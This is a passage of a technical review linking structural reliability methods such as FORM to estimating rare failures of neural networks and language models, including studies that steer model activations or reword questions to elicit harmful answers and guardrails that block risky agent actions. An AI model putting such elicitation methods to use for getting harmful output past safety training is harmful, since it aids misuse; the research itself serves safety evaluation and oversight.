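JCSS's *Reliability* also limits the error from the calculation method, stating that an approximate method should not overestimate β by more than 5% of the target. At a target of 3.8, this allows the true failure probability to be about twice the computed one, and at 4.7 about three times.

### Two tails that fit the same data

The assumed distributions can matter much more than the approximation. Suppose 50 years of records show that the largest snow load each year averages 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst could match that mean and standard deviation exactly with either a lognormal distribution or a Gumbel distribution, which is a common choice for yearly maxima.

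Engineers can't tell from the records which distribution is right. The cumulative probabilities under the two never differ by more than about 0.03. With 50 observations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of fit, rejects a distribution specified in advance only if the gap between it and the data is at least about 0.19. Even the load with a 1 in 50 chance of being exceeded each year differs by only 3%, at 1.47 units for the lognormal and 1.52 for the Gumbel.

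Now consider a roof that collapses under 2.5 units.

| Distribution | Yearly probability of collapse | β for 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 870,000 | 4.73 |
| Gumbel | 1 in 27,000 | 3.96 |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 33. With the lognormal, the roof meets the Eurocode's target for homes and offices, but with the Gumbel it misses even the lower target for greenhouses. FORM adds no error here, because there is only one variable and the failure boundary is a single point. The whole difference comes from the probabilities the two distributions give to loads far larger than any in the records.

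Code writers can limit the effect of a wrong distribution by using the same type in every design case. Köhler and colleagues do this with a Gumbel distribution for wind, snow and imposed loads. If that is wrong for snow, it is wrong for every snow-loaded roof, so the error tends to cancel when those roofs are compared. It won't cancel when a roof that fails under snow is compared with a floor that fails under its own weight, because the floor's failure probability doesn't depend on the tail of the snow distribution.

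### Notional probabilities and real beliefs

Many engineers conclude that the computed probability is "notional" or "operational", meaning it is good for comparing designs and calibrating codes but does not predict how often structures fail. The Eurocode's annex on reliability analysis takes this position. JCSS likewise calls its targets "formal failure probability requirements", which apply only if quality control prevents gross errors. It adds that the targets describe structures as designed, "not as built".

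BSI notes that the Eurocode's reliability requirements relate to structural members, which is another reason not to read the target as the chance that a building will collapse. A building has many members. In some buildings, one can fail without causing a collapse, while in others the failure of any one of several would be enough.

The opposing view is that the number should be a real degree of belief that the analyst would be willing to bet on. On this view, an analyst who doesn't know the tail can still give a real probability by including that uncertainty in the calculation. Someone who finds the lognormal and the Gumbel equally credible should average the two results, which gives a yearly collapse probability of about 1 in 52,000, nearly all of it from the more pessimistic distribution.

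The best argument for this view is that JCSS sets its targets by cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the failure probability by the cost of failure. That makes sense only if the probability is real. A notional probability is enough to rank two designs, but not to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose €2,000 of extra steel would prevent a failure costing €100 million. If the failure probability is 7 in 100,000, the steel saves €7,000 on average and is worth buying. If it is really 7 in a million, the steel saves €700 on average and isn't worth buying.

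On the belief view, the computed number has to reflect everything the analyst knows, including that people make mistakes. But hardly anyone who thought about a real office building would put its chance of structural failure at exactly the code's figure. The figure is easier to defend as a conditional belief about how likely failure is if the model is right and nobody has made a serious error. Someone still has to estimate the chance that those conditions don't hold.

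### Failures outside the calculation

Investigators widely regard human error as the main cause of structural failure. The Bragg Report, a British inquiry of the 1970s, found that hardly any failures resulted from a problem beyond the technology of the time. Yet Formichi points out that the reliability requirements in the revised Eurocode do not allow for gross human errors.

If errors cause nine out of ten failures, the actual failure rate is ten times the computed one even when the calculation is perfect. Halving the computed probability would then prevent only 5% of failures, while halving the number of errors would prevent 45%.

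The codes deal with errors separately. For buildings with low consequences of failure, BSI lets designers check their own work. For medium consequences, someone else in the organisation should check it, and for high consequences, a different organisation should. The revised Eurocode also calls for robustness, so that an unforeseen event does not cause disproportionate damage. These measures do not require anyone to estimate the probability of an error or an unforeseen event.

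The Hercílio Luz bridge in Florianópolis, Brazil, shows how far a computed probability can be from experience. It opened in 1926 and hangs from chains of steel bars, and one bar fractured in use. Beck and da Rosa modelled the bridge with 2,275 finite elements and five random variables: the traffic load, the dead weight, two measures of steel strength, and the loss of steel to corrosion. They computed a rupture probability of 1.7 in a billion for that bar. They chose the bar because it had broken, but that does not explain the discrepancy, since even if all of the roughly 300 bars outside the centre span's truss could break independently, the chance of any rupture would be about 1 in 2 million.

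More likely, the model left out whatever broke the bar. It represented the bars as turning freely on their pins, which excludes bending stresses, and it had no variable for cracks. Computing the integral over the same five variables more accurately would not have corrected these omissions. Beck and da Rosa thought the results seemed "fairly reasonable", although they had no independent check.

Computed probabilities are hard to compare with national failure records. A 50-year index of 3.8 corresponds to about 1.4 failures a year per million structures. Köhler and colleagues report no evidence that countries using the less demanding load rules have had more failures in the roughly 20 years of the Eurocodes. But the computed difference between the most and least demanding rules is only about three failures a year per million structures, and failures from human error could easily hide a difference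 of that size. The records therefore neither confirm nor refute the computed values, though they do support the more modest claim that current practice is acceptable.

### Contours of extreme seas

In offshore engineering, the plane approximation has become part of design guidance. The designer of an oil platform has to decide which sea conditions it must withstand, often before settling its shape. An environmental contour is a curve of test conditions, each a combination of variables such as wave height and wave period. *Minimal Convex Environmental Contours* (2023) describes the inverse first-order reliability method (IFORM) as the most popular way to draw these contours, and DNV, a classification society, includes it in its recommended practice on environmental loads.

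FORM computes β from a failure surface, whereas IFORM starts with a chosen β and finds the sea conditions that correspond to it. For a 50-year contour of sea conditions that each last three hours, the target probability is 1 in 146,000, because fifty years contain about 146,000 three-hour intervals. This probability corresponds to β = 4.35. The analyst draws a circle of radius 4.35 in standard normal space and transforms it into a contour of wave heights and wave periods. If the platform survives every condition on and inside the contour, its design point must lie at least 4.35 from the origin. FORM then gives a failure probability of at most 1 in 146,000 per three-hour interval.

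The nominal value is the probability of falling beyond one tangent line to the circle. Under the definitions in *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (Mackay and Haselsteiner, 2020), the probability of falling anywhere outside the circle is exp(−4.35²/2), or about 1 in 13,000, which is 11 times the nominal value. The sea therefore goes outside a "50-year" contour about once every four years, or about every five months with four variables instead of two.

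An alternative, the inverse second-order method (ISORM), chooses a larger circle so that the total probability outside it equals the target. Designers who use it must therefore prepare for much rarer extremes. Mackay and Haselsteiner calculate that a 50-year ISORM contour in two variables reaches values that a single variable would exceed only once in 635 years. With four variables, the figure is 10,950 years.

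Platforms designed with IFORM don't necessarily fail 11 times as often as intended, because many of the conditions outside the contour are harmless, such as low waves with an unusual period. The IFORM estimate of the failure probability is conservative if the failure region is convex, for the same reason that FORM's is, but too low if the failure region wraps around the safe one. In that second case, the total probability outside the contour is only an upper bound. Mackay and Haselsteiner conclude that choosing a contour requires some understanding of the shape of the failure surface. That weakens the method's main attraction, that the designer can draw the contour without knowing the structure.

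The two probabilities are easy to confuse. *Estimating Metocean Environments Associated with Extreme Structural Response* (2024), a critique of contour methods, describes the nominal probability of an IFORM contour as the chance of falling anywhere outside it, which in Mackay and Haselsteiner's terms describes ISORM. The paper also criticizes IFORM for treating failure as either certain or impossible in a given sea, although the response to the same conditions varies by chance. Engineers usually compensate by making the contour somewhat more severe.

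### Equally likely failures that are not equally bad

Even an exact failure probability does not measure how bad the failures are. A floor that sags a millimetre past its limit and one that collapses both count as failures (g ≤ 0). Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point* (2026), propose a second index that accounts for the size of the shortfall.

The buffered failure probability counts near misses along with failures. It is the probability that g falls below a threshold set above zero, at the point where the average of g over all cases below the threshold is zero. The buffered reliability index is −Φ⁻¹ of this probability.

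For example, suppose two systems each have an ordinary failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and each has ten near misses per 1,000 cases with g = 1. In the first system, failures have g = −1, so one near miss balances each failure and the buffered probability is 2 in 1,000. In the second, failures have g = −10, so balancing each failure takes all ten near misses and the buffered probability is 11 in 1,000.

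Broccardo and Royset's example compares two loads on the same lognormal resistance. One load is lognormal, and the other follows an extreme-value distribution with a heavier tail. They chose the parameters so that both give a failure probability of 0.000245, or β = 3.486. The buffered index is 3.208 for the lognormal load and, as expected, lower for the heavy-tailed one, at 3.194. But the buffered probabilities differ by only about 5%. They also computed the buffered indices as distances to a design point, and FORM's error for the beam with the lognormal load was about 5% too. The example is a good illustration of how the index works, but weaker evidence that the index would change a design decision.

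Unlike Hasofer and Lind's distance, the buffered index depends on how the analyst writes g. Replacing g with its cube, for example, makes large shortfalls count for far more. This dependence is partly intended, since the size of g is supposed to measure severity, so the analyst has to choose a g whose values track the actual damage.

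## Estimating rare failures of neural networks and language models

An analyst can test a trained neural network much like a finite-element program, by giving it an input and checking whether the output counts as a failure. The failure probability is the same kind of integral, and estimating it by counting failures takes just as many runs when failures are rare. But the inputs are pixels, words or the random events in a flight simulator, and the limit-state function is sometimes a second neural network that scores the first one's output. Researchers have applied several steps of FORM to such systems, often without using the name.

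### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a simulated system fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing to tell pilots how to avoid approaching aircraft. Failure meant a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

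At each time step, the search chooses the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors, and its reward is the logarithm of their probability. The rewards over an encounter sum to the logarithm of the encounter's probability, so the near-collision with the highest total is the most likely one. If the random events were independent standard normal variables, the total would be −r²/2 plus a constant, where r is the distance from the origin, and the search would be looking for the near-collision closest to the origin, which is the design point.

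The ACAS X simulator was too complicated for the researchers to control every random quantity, so their search chose the seeds of its random number generators. A slightly different seed gives completely different random numbers, so the search couldn't follow slopes toward a failure as a FORM search does.

The researchers tested encounters involving two or three aircraft, and also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers. The search doesn't make a linear approximation at the failure it finds, so it gives no failure probability to check against simulation. The probability of a single encounter can't be used instead, because each encounter involves hundreds of random events, which makes any particular one extremely improbable, even if it is safe. The failure probability also depends on how many other failures there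 are.

The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how engineers estimate that probability separately, using importance sampling to generate more of the encounters likely to end in a near-collision. According to the review, researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, automated driving and language models. It also notes that neither technique guarantees anything about a system's performance, because neither necessarily covers every scenario.

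In research on automated driving, *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) traces the search for likely failures back to the structural engineering work of Hasofer and Lind and of Rackwitz and Fiessler. For estimating the probability of failure, it points to importance sampling and to surrogates that approximate a driving system's failure boundary.

Estimating a car's failure probability also requires a distribution of scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the target as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from those the car will meet in operation. This is the average of the failure probabilities for each type of scenario, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose one type causes 90% of failures, and the analyst assumes it is half as common as it really is. The estimate will then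 be about 45% too low, even if each type's failure probability is accurate.

### Random noise and the nearest misclassified image

Image classifiers are closer to the textbook setting. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) estimates an upper limit on the probability that a network misclassifies a fixed input after random noise is added. If the noise is normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value, dividing the noise by σ gives standard normal space with the clean image at the origin. The design point is then the nearest misclassified image, called the smallest adversarial example in machine learning. If it lies at distance r from the clean image, FORM's estimate is Φ(−r/σ), which is exact for a linear classifier with two classes.

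*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies how robustness to random noise relates to robustness to the worst possible change, extending a known result for linear classifiers to nonlinear ones. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, the noise has σ = 0.1, and the nearest misclassified image is at distance 0.5. Then β = 0.5/0.1 = 5, and noise would fool a linear classifier about once in 3.5 million tries. The noise typically moves the image by 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, eleven times the distance to the nearest misclassified image, but hardly any of that movement is towards the boundary.

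FORM treats a deep network's boundary as a plane, so it misses small curvatures that can add up over the other 3,071 directions. If the boundary in this example bent towards the clean image with a radius of curvature of 1,000 noise standard deviations in each of those directions, Adhikari's formula would give a failure probability of 0.00027, about 900 times FORM's value. Finding the nearest adversarial example is therefore not enough to estimate how often random noise will cause an error.

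In 2019 Stefan Webb and colleagues estimated this kind of probability for image classifiers with adaptive multilevel splitting, which works like subset simulation. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the method moves from one image to the next by a random walk in the space of inputs. This is hard to do with language models, because text changes by whole words or pieces of words rather than by small amounts.

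### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a particular token would get the highest score when the input is random. The paper uses models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and unconnected English words.

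Wu and Hilton estimated reference probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, giving each method a budget of roughly 65,000 model runs. Crude Monte Carlo would rarely find a given token even once with that budget. The reference probabilities covered the whole range, and Wu and Hilton did not use the methods on anything rarer.

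Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first treats each position in the input separately. It uses gradients averaged over a batch of inputs to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target token's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more common in the next batch. Like FORM's tangent plane, this is a linear approximation, so it can miss a logit that rises only when, for example, the last two tokens are the same. The second method can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit.

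The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations, and calculate the probability of the target from that distribution. They don't search for an input that produces the target.

The simpler version is close to Cornell's 1969 reliability index. It takes the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, calculates the gap's mean and standard deviation over random inputs, and assumes the gap is normally distributed. The gap corresponds to the safety margin, except that the rare event happens when the gap rises to zero. Unlike Cornell's index, it needs no linear approximation, because it measures the mean and standard deviation directly.

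The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which it computes the logits. QLD rescales these so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. In the rescaled space, the target token has the largest logit wherever 48,261 linear inequalities hold, one for each other token. QLD searches for the shortest vector that satisfies them all. Wu and Hilton point out that this vector would be the most likely activation that produces the target if the activations were normally distributed, which makes it the design point.

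QLD then splits each of its 65,536 sampled activations into a part along that vector and a remainder. It pairs every part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and estimates the probability as the share of these for which the target wins. This takes little computation, because for each remainder QLD only has to find where the line through it parallel to the vector enters and leaves the winning region. QLD is almost the same as line sampling, except that it counts the sampled parts between those two points instead of using Φ.

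Some methods often returned zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle. They therefore adjusted each method's outputs with the formula ax^c + b, fitting its constants to the true probabilities of the other test tokens. The table gives the typical error after this adjustment, calculated from the squared logarithmic errors they report. A value of 5 means estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 5.

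| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the logit gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better than fitting distributions to activations at every model size. The position-by-position version of importance sampling lost accuracy as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions. Fitting a normal distribution to the logit gap was hardly better than giving every token the same value.

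Wu and Hilton still think the activation methods are worth developing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating hashes as random.

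### Where fitting activations stops resembling FORM

In standard normal space, FORM uses the exact distribution and approximates the failure boundary, while QLD uses the exact boundary, given by the 48,261 inequalities, and approximates the distribution by treating the two parts of each activation as independent. Rescaling makes the parts uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

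The winning region is convex because it is where a set of linear inequalities all hold. If the activations were normal, Φ(−β) would therefore be an upper bound on the target's probability. But real activations have heavier tails, so the true probability could exceed Φ(−β). In Parulekar and Liu's tuning tests, modelling each coordinate as normal gave a median loss about five times higher than using a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A variable with that Student-t distribution, scaled to have variance 1, exceeds 5 with probability 0.00066, about 2,300 times the normal value.

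QLD can perform worst when the failure boundary is flat, which is the ideal case for FORM. If the boundary is perpendicular to the design-point direction, whether a sample fails depends only on its component along that direction. Pairing that component with the remainders of other samples adds no information, so QLD does no better than counting failures among ordinary samples.

### The ranking without known answers

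Wu and Hilton's adjustment requires the true probabilities, which nobody has when estimating an unknown risk. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and tokens using the raw estimates. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code that made its search for the shortest vector wrongly reject some points near the boundary. Wu and Hilton had noticed small bugs in this routine and expected them not to matter, but Parulekar and Liu report that the fix improved QLD's results.

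They added their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations. It uses 2,000 activations and at each level keeps the 40% that come closest to making the target token the most likely output, so reaching a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels. The random moves follow the fitted Student-t distribution.

To compare raw estimates, they designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. In its roughly symmetric form, the loss is about 3 for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10, about 16 for a factor of 100, and about 59 for a factor of 1,000. The averages below therefore depend heavily on the worst estimates.

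| Model | Splitting on activations | QLD | Importance sampling, position by position | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |

The 2024 ranking is reversed. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The earlier adjustment had partly hidden this weakness. Fixing the QLD code also contributed to the reversal.

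The best method depends on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu also used a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily. On the one-layer model, QLD's loss was 7.9 and splitting's was 670. QLD's loss is lower because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but it comes from a false independence assumption and may not have the same sign on another model.

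Repeating the calculation reveals little about its error. When Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on the same tokens, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithmic error. A user who saw five nearly identical estimates could easily trust a number that was wrong by a factor of 100. Breitung's examples show the same problem with subset simulation.

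The fitted distribution can also include activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu reduce this risk by fitting the distribution to activations from real inputs, but they regard the problem as a basic limitation of both activation methods.

These results again cover only probabilities large enough to check by brute force, and the smallest of those reference values are uncertain. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu did not test larger models, natural prompts or outputs longer than one token.

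### Harmful answers from chat models

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model answers a particular question harmfully. They asked five open models 313 harmful questions, sampled 10,000 answers to each, and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its highest-scoring next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

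To reduce the number of samples needed, researchers drew answers from an altered version of each model. They measured how the model's internal activations differ between safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to the activations while the model generated answers, which made harmful answers more common. They weighted each harmful answer in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is importance sampling, with the altered model used in place of a distribution centred on the design point.

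Long answers create the same difficulty that Au and Beck found with many random variables, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each token raised the average squared weight by 5%, a 200-token answer would raise it about 17,000-fold. Angell and colleagues limit this growth by letting the altered model write only the first part of an answer and then switching to the original, so that the remaining ratios equal 1. If the altered model wrote only the first ten tokens, the average squared weight in this example would rise by 63%.

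Most estimates from 1,000 altered samples agreed well with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. However, 10,000 samples are too few to check probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and even at 1 in 10,000 the brute-force estimate depends on about one harmful answer. The comparison also left out questions that had produced no harmful answers.

The paper nevertheless reports much smaller values. For one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it reports a harm probability of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4, which is 20 million times smaller than 1 in 10,000. This estimate might be correct, but the brute-force samples provide no evidence either way. If the original model could also reach a harmful answer by a route that the altered model rarely takes, 1,000 samples would probably miss that route, just as sampling around one design point can miss another.

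The high estimates have better support. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each question 25 times without trying to evade the safety training. When they drew ordinary samples for the wordings with the highest estimated risk, those wordings did produce harmful answers sooner. For Phi-4, the riskiest rewording of the gender question had an estimated harm probability of 0.0015, 300 million times the value for the original wording. When wordings differ this much, knowing which ones people will use matters more than having an accurate estimate for any one of them.

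Mistakes by the judging model also limit these estimates. Suppose 1 in a million of a model's answers is harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the harmless ones. About 99% of flagged answers would then be false alarms, and even a perfect estimate of how often the judge flags an answer would be about 100 times the true risk. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. They also studied only single questions, put to models that have available weights and do not reason before answering.

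Other methods from 2026 aim to work without an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) sets out a general framework for generating rare outputs and estimating their probability. Angell and colleagues describe its method as a Markov chain that favours outputs with high scores, and say its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

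Unfinished answers are hard to score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the ideal score would be the probability that the answer will end in the event. Before the first word, this is the probability the analyst wants to estimate, so any practical method must use a cruder score. Breitung's objection to subset simulation therefore also applies. If most harmful answers begin in a way that scores low, a method that favors high scores will sample few of them.

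### Forecasting from a thousand questions to a million

A developer also needs to know about failures on questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of questions, then extrapolate to larger numbers of questions.

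Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the largest transformed values should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set.

For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 typically succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The exponent falls from 4 to 3. A straight line on the transformed scale multiplies it by ¾ again for each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, so it falls to 2.25 for 10,000 questions and 1.69 for 100,000. That last exponent gives a forecast of about 2% for the riskiest question in 100,000. Halving the second measurement to 1 in 2,000 would have cut the forecast to 0.6%, a nearly fourfold drop.

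Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 questions for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful output. They could compute this from the language model without repeated sampling, which let them check the forecasts against known values.

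The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities, was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

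Some results were better. Forecasts of how often a question's risk would exceed a given level were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while those from the simpler method were wrong by factors in the thousands. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, using 10,000 questions and at least 100 sampled answers to each. The average error was a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were high, which leaves less room for large ratios.

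In all these tests, the larger set had at most about a thousand times as many questions as the smaller one. Widely used models answer billions of questions a day, so forecasting from 1,000 questions would mean extrapolating about twice as far as these tests did on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues argue that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on their graph, but that is true only if the line stays straight. They also assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, which would not hold if people adapted their attacks to the model.

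Extrapolating along a straight line also can't detect a separate group of dangerous questions. Suppose 1 question in 50,000 uses a phrasing that works half the time, and the rest behave as in the example above. A test set of 1,000 questions would contain none of them 98% of the time, in which case the forecast of the highest risk among 100,000 questions would still be about 2%. But 100,000 questions would include at least one such question 86% of the time, and the highest risk would then be at least 50%. This is much like Breitung's two-branch example, where the nearer failure branch couldn't be detected from the values near the origin.

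Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed output because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took too many samples. Angell and colleagues later extended the approach by estimating that probability with importance sampling. They used about 2,300 reworded questions to predict the highest risk among about 5,400 others. The predictions matched well, but the larger set had only a little over twice as many questions.

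*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method from language models to agents that carry out tasks. Its method splits the training tasks into a small set and a large one, and trains the agent so that its worst results on the large set are easier to forecast from the small set. The paper also gives a practical reason to prefer forecasting to importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which deliberately cause many failures during testing. This may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

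## Computing a probability of AI harm from an approximate world model

The experiments on language models estimated how often a model gives a certain kind of answer. Whether an answer harms anyone depends on what people and other machines then do, so estimating the probability of harm also requires a model of the world outside the AI system. Two proposals from 2024 would use such a probability to decide whether a system may run or an action may go ahead.

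### Two proposals that need the number

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

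Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the probability of failure under the world model cannot exceed the stated value. FORM gives such a bound when the failure region is convex. At level 6, the answer is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinite computing time. Breitung's formula is asymptotic too, but it improves only as failure becomes rarer, so extra computing time doesn't help.

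The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, set up a programme around this idea. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) proposed deploying a system only if the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p% under every plausible initial condition. Later that year, *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) widened the scope beyond sound bounds to include some estimates with only asymptotic guarantees.

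Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a narrower problem. An agent proposes an action, and a guardrail has to decide whether to block it without knowing which of many theories of the world is true. Each theory has a posterior weight, its probability given the data so far. If the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, then after enough data the true probability of harm is at most the probability under whichever theory maximises

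P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action).

The proof doesn't give the amount of data needed. For data that are not independent, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm probability among the kept theories as its bound. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ.

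Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. The second also leaves a probability of up to δ that the bound is wrong. Limiting harm to 1 in a million with 95% confidence therefore does not establish that the overall risk is near 1 in a million. That would require a δ of about 1 in a million and an even smaller α, so the guardrail would have to keep very improbable theories.

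Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy problem with ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that used the true theory was too permissive when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

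### What has followed since 2024

ARIA has moved away from its original plan. It stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for formal modelling and verification instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme still aims to express specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but its first applications are in cybersecurity, where a specification can be much narrower than "causes no harm".

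Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, bound a different probability. They propose an AI system that only predicts, and whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. Their theorem covers the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any single level of training loss before training, and C is the factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not directly favour those errors.

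The theorem measures harm under the Bayesian posterior, which may differ from the real world. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or adversarial queries, and it does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, therefore describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee".

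The world model is still the hardest part to supply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research direction but says they "remain challenging to construct". Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use, because errors in memory, evaluation or control can still lead to unsafe decisions.

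Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a model good enough to carry out one plan need not give accurate probabilities for one-in-a-million events, and the analysts might not have access to it. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

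None of these works computes the probability that a general-purpose AI system will cause serious harm.

### Comparing the two problems item by item

| Structural reliability | Harm from an AI system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random variables, such as strength and load | Requests, tool outputs, people's reactions, the system's own random choices | Many are discrete and come in long sequences |
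| Probability density f | World model, or several weighted ones | No agreed distribution |
| Limit-state function g | Safety specification applied to the outcome | Harm is hard to define and to judge |
| Design point | Most likely sequence of events that ends in harm | No natural distance or slope to guide the search |
| Simulation as a check | Runs in a simulator or a closed test environment | The test may leave out real failure paths |
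| Older designs that engineers accept | Earlier AI systems with a good record | The record is short and systems change quickly |

Bengio and colleagues' "cautious" theory also resembles FORM's design point, which is the most likely point of failure. The cautious theory maximises posterior weight times harm probability, so by Bayes' rule it is the theory that would be most probable if harm occurred. FORM uses the design point to estimate the total failure probability, whereas the guardrail uses the cautious theory's harm probability as an upper bound.

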